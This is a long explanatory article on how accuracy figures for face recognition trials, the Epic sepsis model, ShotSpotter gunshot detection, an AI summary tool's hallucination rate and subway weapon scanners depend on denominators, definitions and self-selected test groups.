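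The evidence for this comes from the alternative rule, which raises an alert only when products agree. The opposition members quote the phase-two results for both rules in the Bundesregierung's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018). When a match from any one product was enough, the false positive rate was 0.34% of the people scanned. When products had to agree, it was 0.00018%, or about four people out of two million, but the hit rate fell to roughly two thirds. The rule can't have required all three products to agree, since one of them recognised fewer than a third of the passes, so it probably covered the better two. The products measure resemblance differently, so a stranger who scores high with one usually scores low with the others.

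About 26,000 people a day walked past the test cameras. At that volume, the any-match rule would produce about 88 false alarms a day, and the agreement rule one every three weeks. The government thought the any-match rule might suit a manhunt after a terrorist attack, which seems reasonable, because the police might then accept many wrong alerts to catch one person. For routine use, the agreement rule looks much better, because it removes nearly all the false alarms while losing about a quarter of the hits.

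### Where did 80% and 0.1% come from?

DW, Germany's international broadcaster, reported the ministry's headline figures in 2019. The system recognized 80% of people on average and wrongly identified one person in 1,000. These can't be the figures for the combined system in phase two, which were 91.2% and 0.34%.

The headline figures are probably rounded averages for a single product, judging by a rough reconstruction. In phase two, the two better products had an average hit rate of 79.5%. According to the German federal government, all three products together raised 6,760 false alerts among about 2.01 million people. That is an average false alert rate of 0.11% per product.

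If so, the headline's 80% and 0.11% may not describe the same set of products. The 80% leaves out the weakest product, which raises the average from 63% to 79.5%, while the 0.11% is an average over all three. If the weakest product raised few false alarms, which is plausible because it recognised so few people, the other two would have averaged up to 0.17%. The headline also uses results from the better phase; in phase one, the same two products averaged 66%.

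The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, called the results deliberately embellished. The published counts suggest that the ministry's summary used figures from the better phase and the better products, though they don't show whether this was deliberate. The summary would have been more informative if it had paired the 91% hit rate with the 0.34% false positive rate, or one product's hit rate with the same product's false positive rate.

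### 0.3% of what?

In December 2017, halfway through the trial, the interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, announced a hit rate above 70% and an error rate below 1%. There was confusion over what another figure, 0.3%, was a percentage of. Chase (2017), in *Facial recognition surveillance test extended*, reported for DW that "0.3 percent of matches proved false". Kerstin Demuth of Digitalcourage, a data protection group, called the same 0.3% catastrophic because she applied it to everyone who passes through the station.

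The two readings of the 0.3% figure give false alarm counts that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In phase one, the volunteers walked past the cameras about 41,000 times, or some 220 times a day, so a hit rate of 70% gives about 155 correct matches a day. If 0.3% of matches were false, the station would have had about one false alarm every two days. If the 0.3% referred to travellers, the test cameras alone would have produced 78 a day, and cameras covering all 106,000 people who use the station daily would have produced about 320.

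Demuth's reading was correct. The government later confirmed that it calculates its false-alarm rate by dividing by the total number of people. Its counts also rule out the other reading. The police found 4,397 false alerts on the days they checked in phase one. For those to be 0.3% of matches, the software would have had to make almost 1.5 million matches, but it scanned only about 930,000 people on those days.

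Close to half of the matches were in fact false. On the days the police checked in phase two, the volunteers passed 6,835 times and the systems missed 567 of those passes. That leaves about 6,270 correct matches against 6,760 false ones, a precision of 48%. Even this figure depends on how common the volunteers were, at about one in every 300 people scanned. If one passer-by in 10,000 were wanted, the same combined system would have a precision below 3%.

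De Maizière answered critics that ordinary police work also leads to mistaken identifications. An officer with a wanted poster looks for people who resemble the picture, he said, and "the percentage of mistakes made is a lot higher". That may well be true, but he was comparing percentages with different denominators. An officer who stops ten people because of a poster, nine of them wrongly, has an error rate of 90% of the people stopped. A camera that wrongly flags 0.3% of passers-by flags 78 innocent people a day at the same spot.

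The government also expected officers to spot false matches by comparing the two pictures on a screen. The trial didn't test whether they could, and officers in the London trials often got this wrong.

### Which figures do volunteers improve?

Volunteers mainly raise the hit rate. A wanted person who knows about the cameras can pull down a cap, look at a phone or take the route marked as free of face recognition. This makes it hard to accept the government's view that there was "no reason" to expect different results in real use. The government based that view on the fact that the Federal Police gave volunteers no instructions on how to walk past the cameras and told those who asked to behave naturally.

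Critics made this point before and after the trial. FIfF, an association of German computer scientists, recalled that the Federal Criminal Police had tested face recognition at Mainz station ten years earlier, and that the test had failed largely because people didn't look towards the cameras. The campaign group Endstation objected in *Zum Abschlussbericht Südkreuz* (2018) that the police had used prizes to encourage cooperation, chosen a modern, well-lit station and never tested uncooperative passers-by. The prizes may matter least, because if they went to the people recorded most often, they rewarded frequent visits more than looking at the camera.

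Poor picture quality can greatly increase the share of people that face recognition software misses. *Klagebegründung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main* (2026), a legal brief published by the civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, cites tests by the US standards institute NIST. With good frontal portraits, the software missed 0.1% of the people it should have found. With poorer pictures, such as those from surveillance cameras, it missed up to 20%, depending on the algorithm.

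The brief then makes its own denominator mistake. It takes the 0.1% to mean one error per 1,000 people and adds that a busy station sees that many people in a short time. But only people on the watchlist can be missed, so 1,000 travellers who aren't on it would produce no misses, however bad the software is.

The case concerns a current pilot around Frankfurt's main station, which about 500,000 people use every day. Officers set the match threshold themselves each time they use the system, so a hit rate from any earlier trial would be a poor guide to how well a particular search works.

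Volunteers had much less influence on the Südkreuz false positive rate, because it was measured on ordinary travellers. The short watchlist made that rate look better. Phase two compared each face with pictures of about 200 people, while the police's final report used the example of 600 Islamists whom the authorities consider dangerous. If false alarms grow in proportion to the list, a list of 600 would raise the combined rate from 0.34% to about 1%, or some 260 false alarms a day at the test cameras.

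It is unclear whether some features of the group raised or lowered the hit rate. The government said the volunteers mirrored the station's users, but it had set no quotas, and it gave no breakdown by age, sex and skin colour when the opposition members asked for one. The 312 people in phase one passed about 130 times each on average. Because the hit rate is a share of passes, it gives most weight to the most regular commuters, whose characteristics are unknown.

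The trial also had no required recognition rate. Before any results were in, the Bundesregierung said that success depended only on whether the technology brought the police significant added value. After the trial, the Bundesministerium des Innern restated much the same criterion and concluded that the technology had met it. Horst Seehofer, who had succeeded de Maizière, announced that the system had proved itself well enough for broad use.

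### Fifty volunteers at a carnival

The city of Nice tested live face recognition at its carnival in 2019 with 50 volunteers, most of them recruited from the municipality. People who work for the organiser of a test are likely to know its purpose and want it to succeed, which would raise the hit rate in the same way as at Südkreuz, and perhaps by more.

Fifty people is also a very small sample. Even if the system had recognised all of them on a single pass, the result would still be compatible with a system that misses about one person in 17.

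The city asked the French data protection regulator, CNIL, to assess the experiment. CNIL said it could not because the city had not provided enough information. According to Ragazzi and colleagues, what was missing in particular was "quantified elements on the effectiveness of the technical device" and any account of the possible effects of bias in the software. The Südkreuz test, by contrast, provided enough counts for outsiders to recalculate the headline figure.

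### Paid extras in a real crowd

Testing without recruited people would be worse, because there would be no hit rate at all. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, deals with the problem by recruiting differently and by stating what its test leaves out. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) uses video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The organisers placed 401 recruited people among roughly 132,000 members of the public. Most of the 401 came from agencies that supply actors and extras, and the rest were teenage police cadets.

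Each volunteer was supposed to walk past the cameras ten times and have a barcode scanned after every walk, which gave 3,988 logged passes. The laboratory later ran the video through the software twice. To measure hits, it used a watchlist containing the volunteers and about 180,000 other custody pictures. To measure false alarms, it took the volunteers off the list, so any alert on one of them was false. It discarded alerts on the public because it couldn't tell who they were.

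At a threshold that police have used in practice, the software recognised the hired extras on 89% of their passes. Hiring extras makes it less likely that the group consists of people keen on the technology, and the organisers could choose them to include enough women and men from different ethnic groups. But the extras still cooperated. The organisers told them to walk normally and not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, though they didn't need to look at it. The watchlist photos were taken on the same day as the walks, whereas a real custody picture may be years old.

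According to a footnote, some people in a real crowd hide their faces, deliberately or not, and the test covers only faces the system gets to process. A reader can therefore correct for evasion. If, hypothetically, a third of wanted people kept their faces out of view and the software recognised 89% of the rest, the hit rate in use would be about 59%. The real share would be very hard to measure, but 89% is clearly an upper estimate for people trying not to be found. Even among the cooperative recruits, the rate varied from 84% to 93% between deployments.

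The false positive rate has a different weakness, because it is based on false alerts for only three people. The laboratory's recruits made fewer than 4,000 passes, and these three triggered seven false alerts with a watchlist of about 180,000 people. The laboratory divided that rate by 100 to estimate one false alert per 57,000 passes with a list of 1,800. The scaling is reasonable, but with so few people the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more. Police at Südkreuz got a much firmer count of false alarms because they also checked alerts on ordinary travellers.

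### Developers who won't work without AI

Self-selection can also make a system look worse than it is. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large software projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one.

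The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Random assignment makes this good evidence about those developers, those tasks and the tools of early 2025. The study can't show how AI would have affected developers who didn't join or tasks that nobody listed.

That gap became serious when METR repeated the experiment, starting in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

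Random assignment can't correct for developers' choices about which tasks to submit, because it applies only to the tasks they submit. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer submits only the tasks on which AI makes no difference, even a perfectly run experiment will measure a saving of zero.

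The hit rate at Südkreuz was too high because the people most likely to evade the cameras were missing from the test. METR's second experiment probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most, so it underestimated the time saved. Developers who returned from the first study were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the real gain was probably larger but said its data were too weak to show how much.

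## Why did a widely used sepsis alarm do worse in hospitals than its reported accuracy?

Hospitals can count the sepsis cases an alarm missed because patients' records eventually show who had the condition. But an alarm helps only if it sounds before doctors recognize sepsis themselves, and a performance figure can easily include alerts that came later.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the patient's organs start to fail. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, and doctors often can't be sure a patient has it while it is developing. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want as much warning as they can get.

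Epic Systems makes the records software used by 56% of American hospitals and health systems. It also supplies an alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses data from the patient's electronic record, such as test results and medication, to compute a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff receive an alert if the score reaches the hospital's threshold. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The company reported that the model's AUC, which measures how well the scores rank patients by risk, was 0.76 to 0.83.

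### Eight patients checked for each case found

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They reviewed 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's hospital, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model had a hit rate of 33% and a precision of 12%, and it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

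About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. On a ward that admits 100 such patients, 18 would trigger an alert, and 2 of those 18 would have sepsis. Another 5 patients would have sepsis but not trigger an alert in time. Based on the unrounded figures, staff would check about eight patients for each case they found, even if they checked each patient only the first time the alarm went off.

Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of the US health authorities. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, didn't think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

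The definition of sepsis seems to matter a lot. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study that identified cases by billing codes and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 from three outside studies. The patients matter too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

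### Would another threshold have helped?

Epic disputed the 2021 results in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that a hospital needs to do first. It also said they had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while doctors and nurses on a ward would want a higher one with fewer false alarms.

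Epic is right that each hospital has to make this trade-off. But a threshold of 6 was within the company's recommended range of 5 to 8, and Michigan's hospital used it for its alerts. The model missed two thirds of cases at that threshold, and would have missed more at a higher one. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which summarises performance at every threshold.

The company also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients in the study who might otherwise have been missed. This figure is more useful than the AUC because it counts only patients for whom an alert could have made a difference. The model flagged about 6,900 stays, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients for each of the 183. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a check takes and how many of the 183 would have been saved by earlier treatment.

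The 183 were about 7% of all patients with sepsis, not 7% "of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician", as Jercich writes. The model must have caught a larger share of the missed patients, so the wrong denominator made it look worse here.

An alert threshold that staff can usually cope with may overwhelm them in a different month. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue* reports that daily sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% in the three weeks after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after staff complained that there were too many.

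### Alerts that came after the doctors suspected sepsis

Doctors usually act before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. They may order a blood culture to look for bacteria, a test for lactate (a substance that builds up when organs get too little oxygen), antibiotics or intravenous fluids. These orders go into the electronic record, where the model can use them. An alert that follows such an order may be correct, but the doctor learns little from it.

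*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's performance came from late predictions. The study covered 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and calculated the results three times, discarding more of the later predictions each time.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Hit rate | Precision |
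|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the alerts were about as precise as picking patients at random, since about 5% of all patients had sepsis. Most of the model's apparent accuracy came from predictions made after clinicians had begun to test or treat patients.

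The middle row is the usual way to evaluate such models, and it leaves out everything after the official onset. This is less fair than it sounds, because in 85% of the sepsis cases at least one of the orders came before that onset. Another common definition, Sepsis-3, also puts the onset late. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and, on average, recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset.

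Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers on the 2024 study, suspects that some of the data the model uses "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis" (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). This is plausible because the model's inputs included antibiotics, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used no clinicians' orders, only data such as vital signs and past visits. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of Epic's drop between the last two rows may therefore just reflect how hard it is to predict sepsis early, when the record contains little information.

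The last row is arguably too strict, because doctors also order lactate tests for other reasons. When Kamran and colleagues excluded only predictions made after an order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was 0.55, which is slightly better but still close to chance.

Some readers have mistaken these AUCs for percentages of patients. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* states that the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but 0.87 was the AUC, and the hit rate was 79%.

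### Counting patients or counting predictions

The alarm calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one hospital stay can easily produce a hundred predictions. Most studies keep only the highest score from each stay, so a patient without sepsis who sets off the alarm every morning for a week counts as a single false alarm. Studies can instead judge each prediction separately, by whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours. This is closer to what a nurse wants to know when an alert appears.

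The time window for counting sepsis makes a large difference to the alarm's measured precision. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 7,183 visits to two Houston emergency departments in which the original model raised an alert. Sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of them, a precision of 7.6%. Counting sepsis at any time during the stay raised the number to 2,253 and precision to 31.4%, but in half of those cases the patient already had sepsis when the alert appeared.

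In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same data by patient and by prediction. They used a revised version of the model, which Epic released in 2022, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. For the prediction-level evaluation, they took each patient's highest score from the past two hours, repeating this every hour, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

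| | One score per stay | Scores throughout the stay |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Precision | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

Tuttle and colleagues conclude that the per-stay method tends to inflate the model's results. For patients with sepsis, the method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, while for everyone else it used the highest score of the whole stay. The longer window should leave more time for false alarms, but half of the patients without sepsis had left within about five hours. The method also ignored false alarms that went off more than eight hours before a patient developed sepsis.

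Hospitals often mute an alarm for some hours after staff have dismissed it. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour pause, the AUC fell to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early false alarm, and the pause then suppressed the later, correct alert. Muting reduces the burden on staff, but the hit rate measured without muting no longer applies.

Either way of counting can be appropriate, depending on how a hospital uses the alarm. A hospital that wants a list of patients to watch closely can use the per-stay figures, but one that plans to interrupt a nurse with every alert needs the per-alert figures.

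### Is the revised model better?

The revised model is clearly better than the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on the same patients at four American health systems, covering 227,091 hospital encounters. Measured per hospital stay, the original had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, depending on the health system, and the revised model had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. With thresholds set so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases, precision rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. This time, Epic's own figure for the revised model, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, was consistent with the results.

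The timing problem also seems much smaller. When Wong and colleagues left out predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell by only about 0.02. Dutta and colleagues tested the revised model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital system, and likewise report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis. But for the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only predictions from before the first lactate order.

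Epic's point about local tuning looks stronger now than it did in 2021. All four health systems had tuned the revised model on their own past patients, but the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases still ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts or miss far more cases than it expected.

The newer AUCs are not directly comparable with the 0.63 from 2021, because the newer studies include many people who visited an emergency department and went home. Most of these patients are easy to recognise as low-risk. In Dutta and colleagues' study, they made up 68% of encounters, and almost none had sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases.

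False alarms are still a heavy burden. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, or 4 to 8 when counted over the whole stay. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the revised model in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

### Do sepsis alarms save lives?

Johns Hopkins University studied its own alarm, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), while staff at five hospitals were using it. Over two years, TREWS identified 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Scientific American reported that the results suggested earlier diagnosis and fewer deaths.

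The 38% figure for TREWS can't be compared with the 12% precision of Epic's original model, because TREWS alerts counted as confirmed if a clinician agreed with them, while the Michigan researchers checked Epic's alerts against fixed criteria.

Among patients with sepsis who had triggered a TREWS alert, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours died less often than the rest. But the study didn't assign patients to these groups at random or compare them with patients at hospitals without TREWS. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients with complex illnesses or unusual symptoms, who may have been more likely to die in any case. A quick response may also be a sign of a well-staffed ward. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, but only those in the records. The university and two of the researchers also have a financial interest in the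 system.

Epic answered the 2024 study similarly, by pointing to organisations that had published benefits for patients. Dutta and colleagues discuss one such study, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the alarm's introduction. The study identified patients by billing codes, and they warn that staff looking harder for sepsis may also record milder cases. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 cases a year and 20 of those patients die. If an alarm leads it to diagnose another 50 mild cases, all of whom survive, the death rate falls from 20% to 13% even though the same 20 patients die.

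*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of different alarms and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them. This suggests that an alarm can be worth having even if most of its alerts are wrong. A more convincing test would introduce an alarm at randomly chosen hospitals and count deaths among all their patients, since that denominator doesn't change when doctors diagnose more sepsis.

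## Who counts the errors, and what counts as one?

Hospitals usually find out eventually which patients had sepsis, but police who respond to a report of gunfire often find an empty street and can't tell whether somebody fired a gun and left or the noise was a firework. Whoever calculates an accuracy figure has to decide how to count such cases, and that decision can change the figure more than improving the system would.

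The best-documented example is ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector used by over 170 cities. Microphones on rooftops and lamp posts pick up loud bangs. Software works out where each bang came from and discards most that aren't gunfire. Employees of its maker, SoundThinking (also called ShotSpotter until 2023), listen to the rest and decide, ideally within a minute, whether to alert the police.

### Errors that customers report

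ShotSpotter advertised "a 97% accuracy rate, including a 0.5% false positive rate", and said both figures came directly from police departments' reports. A false positive here is an alert when nobody fired a gun, and the rate is a share of alerts, so the company was claiming 99.5% precision. The 97% also accounts for gunfire that the sensors missed, gunfire that staff dismissed as something else, and alerts that were more than 25 metres off.

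The company paid Edgeworth Economics, a consulting firm, to check these figures. *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) confirmed an accuracy of 97.63% for 2022, with false positives at 0.36%, or about 970 of 270,367 alerts. But an error was counted only if a police department reported it and the company investigated and agreed. If the department said nothing, the alert counted as correct. Officers who find nothing at the scene probably have little reason to complain, since they don't know that the alert was false.

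Edgeworth considered whether some police departments might report too few errors. When it removed the tenth of departments that reported least, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But this test only compares departments with one another, so it can't detect a problem they all share. If every department reported only one in twenty of its false alerts, the true share of false alerts would be about 7% instead of 0.36%, and removing the departments that reported least would hardly change the result, because the rest would underreport just as much.

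A developer could measure errors without relying on complaints by firing guns and setting off fireworks near the sensors at known times, then counting how many of each the system reports as gunfire. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, argues that developers of forensic methods are supposed to validate them and analyze their error rates, and that SoundThinking has largely ignored this process.

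### What officers found at the scene

Two city watchdogs used a much stricter definition of success, counting an alert only if the police found evidence. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covered all 50,176 alerts that led to a police response between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of those cases.

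The inspectors' headline figure of 9.1% is a share of all 50,176 alerts, but 8,346 of those had no recorded outcome. As a share of the 41,830 that did, the figure is 10.9%. The inspectors had also kept 8,379 records that the dispatch centre had tagged as duplicates. The two groups are so close in size that they may largely be the same records, in which case 10.9% is the better figure.

Neither percentage measures how often ShotSpotter was right about gunfire. The 4,556 cases include illegal gun possession, so an officer who went to investigate a firework and found somebody carrying a gun could have added to the total. More importantly, officers closed 70.5% of the cases with a recorded outcome under a code that means only "other police service", which doesn't distinguish a firework from a shooting that left no trace. The inspectors concluded only that the responses rarely produce documented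 evidence of a gun-related crime.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) is more informative because the New York police use a separate category for alerts they believe to be false. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), classified 47 (5%) as unfounded, for instance because of firecrackers, and couldn't confirm the other 771 (82%). In the other months the auditors sampled, officers confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts.

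### How accurate could ShotSpotter be?

SoundThinking's *Misinformation in the NYC Comptroller's Report* objects to treating an unconfirmed shooting as a false alert. The company points out that people who fire guns don't wait for the police and often pick up the shell casings. The New York police added that later investigation may confirm some shootings, though they don't track how many. The company is right that a lack of evidence doesn't rule out gunfire. But these alerts are still unconfirmed, and the 97% figure counts them as correct unless somebody complains.

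The New York counts allow a wide range of values for precision, depending on how many of the 771 unconfirmed alerts were real gunfire.

| Share of unconfirmed alerts that were gunfire | Precision in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| A quarter | 33% |
| Half | 54% |
| Three quarters | 74% |
| All | 95% |

Precision was above 13%, because some shooters certainly leave no evidence. It was also very probably below 95%, because a precision of 95% would mean officers had identified every false alert. For precision to reach 90%, about 94% of the unconfirmed alerts would have to be real. The data can't narrow the range much further.

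But they do conflict with the company's figure, since even 95% is lower than the 99.5% it advertised. The 47 unfounded alerts alone were 5% of New York's total that month, about fourteen times the 0.36% that Edgeworth had confirmed across all customers for 2022. New York may have more fireworks than other places, especially in June, and one month is a small sample. Also, many alerts that officers considered false probably never became complaints.

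SoundThinking supports its case with a study from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, which found that people rarely call 911 about gunfire. According to the Chicago inspectors, the study found that 12.4% of incidents in Washington, DC, led to a call. But its subtitle is "New Evidence Using ShotSpotter Data", so the denominator seems to depend on ShotSpotter being right. If half of the alerts in that data were false and nobody called 911 about them, residents would have reported about 25% of the real gunfire.

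In New York, 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings (73%) also led to a 911 call. That percentage overstates how often gunfire in general leads to a 911 call, because the police accept a call as one way of confirming a shooting. The other 33 shootings are the best evidence in the audit that ShotSpotter is useful, since the police might not have heard about them otherwise. The police got one such case for every 28 alerts. If only one officer responded each time, officers spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they couldn't confirm, or about 13 hours for each of the 33.

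Critics have chosen narrow definitions too. End Police Surveillance's *Research Findings* reports that only 54 of 2,330 alerts in Houston led to or were linked to an arrest. An arrest requires the police to find the shooter, so even a perfect detector could have a very low arrest rate.

Unverified alerts can also affect people who were nowhere near a gunshot. The Chicago inspectors searched officers' reports of street stops and found another 1,366 that mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't match any particular alert. In a sample of 72 of these, many referred to how often alerts occurred in the area. If officers treat a neighbourhood as more dangerous because it has many alerts, false alerts add to that suspicion even if nobody counts them as errors.

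### A target that false alarms help to meet

New York's contract requires ShotSpotter to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers. This is meant to be a hit rate, but the contract calculates it as follows:

performance = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The formula counts every alert as a detected shooting. In Manhattan in July 2022, the company sent 95 alerts, and the police told it about 18 shootings that it had missed or dismissed. The result was 95/113, or 84%, below the target. If the company had sent another 67 alerts, all of them false, the result would have been 162/180, or exactly 90%.

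The formula also counts misses only when there is evidence of a shooting, but counts hits without such evidence. Across the city, officers confirmed only 20% of alerts that month. If the same was true in Manhattan, about 19 of the 95 alerts were confirmed shootings, and counting only confirmed shootings as hits or misses would give 19/37, or 51%. This rough estimate may still be too high, because the police can't report a missed shooting unless they hear about it some other way.

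SoundThinking (2024) nevertheless relied on the contract's 90% standard in its formal reply to the audit, saying the company exceeded it the overwhelming majority of the time. That is true, and the auditors agreed, but it doesn't address their complaint that the standard ignores false alarms.

The dispute continued when the police tried to renew the contract. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* explains that the comptroller refused to register the renewal in February 2025 because it broke the city's procurement rules. The comptroller's office repeated that the contract has no penalties for false alerts. SoundThinking called it "wholly incorrect" to say that the contract lacks performance standards and penalties. The two statements can both be true, because the penalties in the audited contract are for missing gunfire.

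The apparent gain in response times also depends on which 911 calls are used for comparison. In publicly available figures, officers appeared to arrive five minutes sooner after ShotSpotter alerts than after 911 calls, but those calls included burglaries and knife assaults. When the auditors compared alerts only with calls about shots fired outdoors, the difference was 1 minute 38 seconds. The police replied that callers often hesitate before dialling, which would make the real advantage larger, but nobody has measured this delay.

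### One severe error per 100,000 what?

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' condition and treatment for doctors and nurses. Language models sometimes make up details, called hallucinations. In a press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. By 2024, according to the Texas Attorney General, the company was advertising a rate below 1 per 100,000, a hundred times lower.

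The 2023 release doesn't define a severe hallucination. A made-up allergy presumably counts, but it's unclear whether a wrong date or a slightly wrong dose does. A definition that covered only errors likely to kill a patient would give a very low rate even if the summaries were full of smaller mistakes. Leaving out something important may be just as dangerous as inventing something, but it isn't a hallucination, so the rate wouldn't include it.

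The error rate also depends on the denominator. In the press release, the company's chief executive talked about errors per summary, but the later slogan, as the Attorney General quoted it, has no unit. If a summary has 20 sentences, one severe error per 100,000 sentences is one per 5,000 summaries.

The release also leaves out how many summaries anyone checked. A reviewer would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. The chief executive expected the rate to fall below one in a million. Checking that would take about three million summaries, three times as many as the software had written at the time.

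Pieces could have relied on corrections by the doctors and nurses who used the summaries. The press release quotes a hospital executive who took comfort in how few edits clinicians had made. But corrections would have the same weakness as ShotSpotter's complaints, since a busy doctor who doesn't notice an invented detail won't correct it. The release also compared the 0.1% with studies in which up to 10% of patients' medical records contained serious factual errors. A medical record can cover many years and run to hundreds of pages, so it has far more room for an error than a summary.

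The Attorney General, Ken Paxton, alleged that Pieces' metrics were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company their patients' data. The state and the company settled in September 2024. Under the agreement, Pieces must define any metric it advertises for its AI's output and explain how it calculated the metric. It must also make sure that hospital staff understand how far they should rely on the software, as Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports. The company says it paid no financial penalty.

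These terms address the right problem, because a hospital that knew the definition of "severe", the unit and the number of summaries checked could judge the claim for itself. However, the agreement lasts only five years, and Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the state could end it after one.

### Weapon scanners in the subway

In the summer of 2024, New York tested Evolv's weapon scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. The police published the results in a four-sentence statement. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 118 false positives in 2,749 scans, "a rate of 4.29%". The scanners also found 12 knives and no guns, according to CBS News.

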